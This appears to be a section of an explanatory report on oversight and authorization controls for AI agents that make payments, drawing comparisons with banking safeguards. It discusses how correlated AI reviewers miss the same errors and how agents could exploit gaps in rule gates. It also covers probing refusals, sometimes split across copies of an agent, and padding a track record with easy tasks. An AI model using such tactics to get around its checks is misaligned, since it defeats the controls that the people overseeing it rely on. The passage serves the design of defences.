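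*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a final check with an approval that covers one exact action, expires and works only once. If the agent changes the recipient or the amount, it needs a new approval, as with dynamic linking in European payments. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, and exactly one succeeded. They acknowledge that the design doesn't establish whether the evidence behind an approval is true. A forged order with a genuine credential would therefore pass if the gate required no other evidence.

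### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

An AI agent and its AI reviewer may be copies of the same model, whereas two bank employees are different people even if they have the same training.

Using reviewer models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful actions get past both. That share rises to 2.8% if the correlation is 0.2, and to 7.9% if it is 0.77. In the last case, the second reviewer would catch only about a fifth of what the first one missed.

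The forecasting models are now old, but there is little reason to expect better models to solve the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which larger, more accurate ones made more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using judges with different designs may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of judge. These studies mostly concern forecasts, tests and text grading, so the miss rates for dangerous actions could be quite different.

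*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recommends stronger authorization, with fewer shared failure modes, for actions with greater potential consequences. Giving the reviewer better information can also help. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge given only an answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the researchers also gave it three source passages, it flagged the answer.

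A proof checker has very different weaknesses from a language model, which makes it a good second check. But it can still approve a model's mistake if the model wrote that mistake into the rule. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI could draft formal contracts from ordinary instructions. Suppose the same model drafts the family's contract and plans the trip, and it wrongly takes "€2,000 for the trip" to exclude flights. The agent could then book expensive flights with a valid proof that each booking complies with the contract.

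To guard against this, they suggest that the drafting system look for outcomes that the contract allows but the parties might not want. The family could review a few examples before signing, which is far less tiring than approving every booking. This would help only if the examples included the flights, and the researchers have not yet tested the idea.

### Speed and the search for gaps

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene. A proof checker can handle more requests than a person, but an agent's speed also helps it find gaps in the rule that the checker enforces.

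Suppose one in 10,000 possible requests would do harm that the rule fails to forbid. A clerk who makes 20 requests a day would come across one by chance after about 500 working days on average, while an agent that tries 1,000 a day would take ten days. An agent that searches deliberately could find one much sooner. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent that optimizes within the rules exploits exactly the gaps between the rules and the protection they were meant to provide.

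Their gate also gives the agent a reason for each refusal. An honest agent can use the reason to correct its request, but a dishonest one can use it to learn what the gate allows. European banks must not reveal which authentication factor was wrong, for much the same reason. A company could keep the explanations but limit this kind of probing by suspending an agent after, say, five refusals of the same kind. It would have to count refusals across all copies of the agent, or the copies could divide the probing among themselves.

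A good record should not let an agent exceed its limits either. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a ceiling on the agent's authority that only the user can raise, however well the agent has performed. Below the ceiling, the agent can earn more authority by showing evidence that it is reliable. According to the paper, this process can't serve as a security control if the agent can manufacture the evidence. An agent that chose its own tasks, for instance, could build a good record by completing a hundred easy ones.

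### Short loss records

Banks can draw on decades of loss data, including the 1.29 million events in ORX's database, while the collection of coding-agent incidents described earlier has 290 reports from about two years.

Records of AI failures may also go out of date sooner, because companies keep replacing their models. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, sellers tried nine times to charge each model twice for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time, so even a long record for one would have been a poor guide to the other.

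A company can test an AI agent far more cheaply than a bank can test its staff. The tools that accompany *Agentic Commerce Bench* can run an agent against simulated sellers that overcharge or add hidden fees, before the agent handles real money. If a gate stops all of 3,000 independent harmful test requests, its miss rate for requests like those is probably below 0.1%. That figure doesn't apply to kinds of attack that the testers didn't think of.

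Ciliberto and colleagues recommend reporting completed tasks and refusals alongside violations. When nobody can prove an assumption, such as that a payment service will charge no more than it quoted, they suggest that the parties agree in advance who is responsible and what happens if the assumption fails. For example, if the service overcharges, comparing the charge with its statement could trigger a refund from money set aside at the start.
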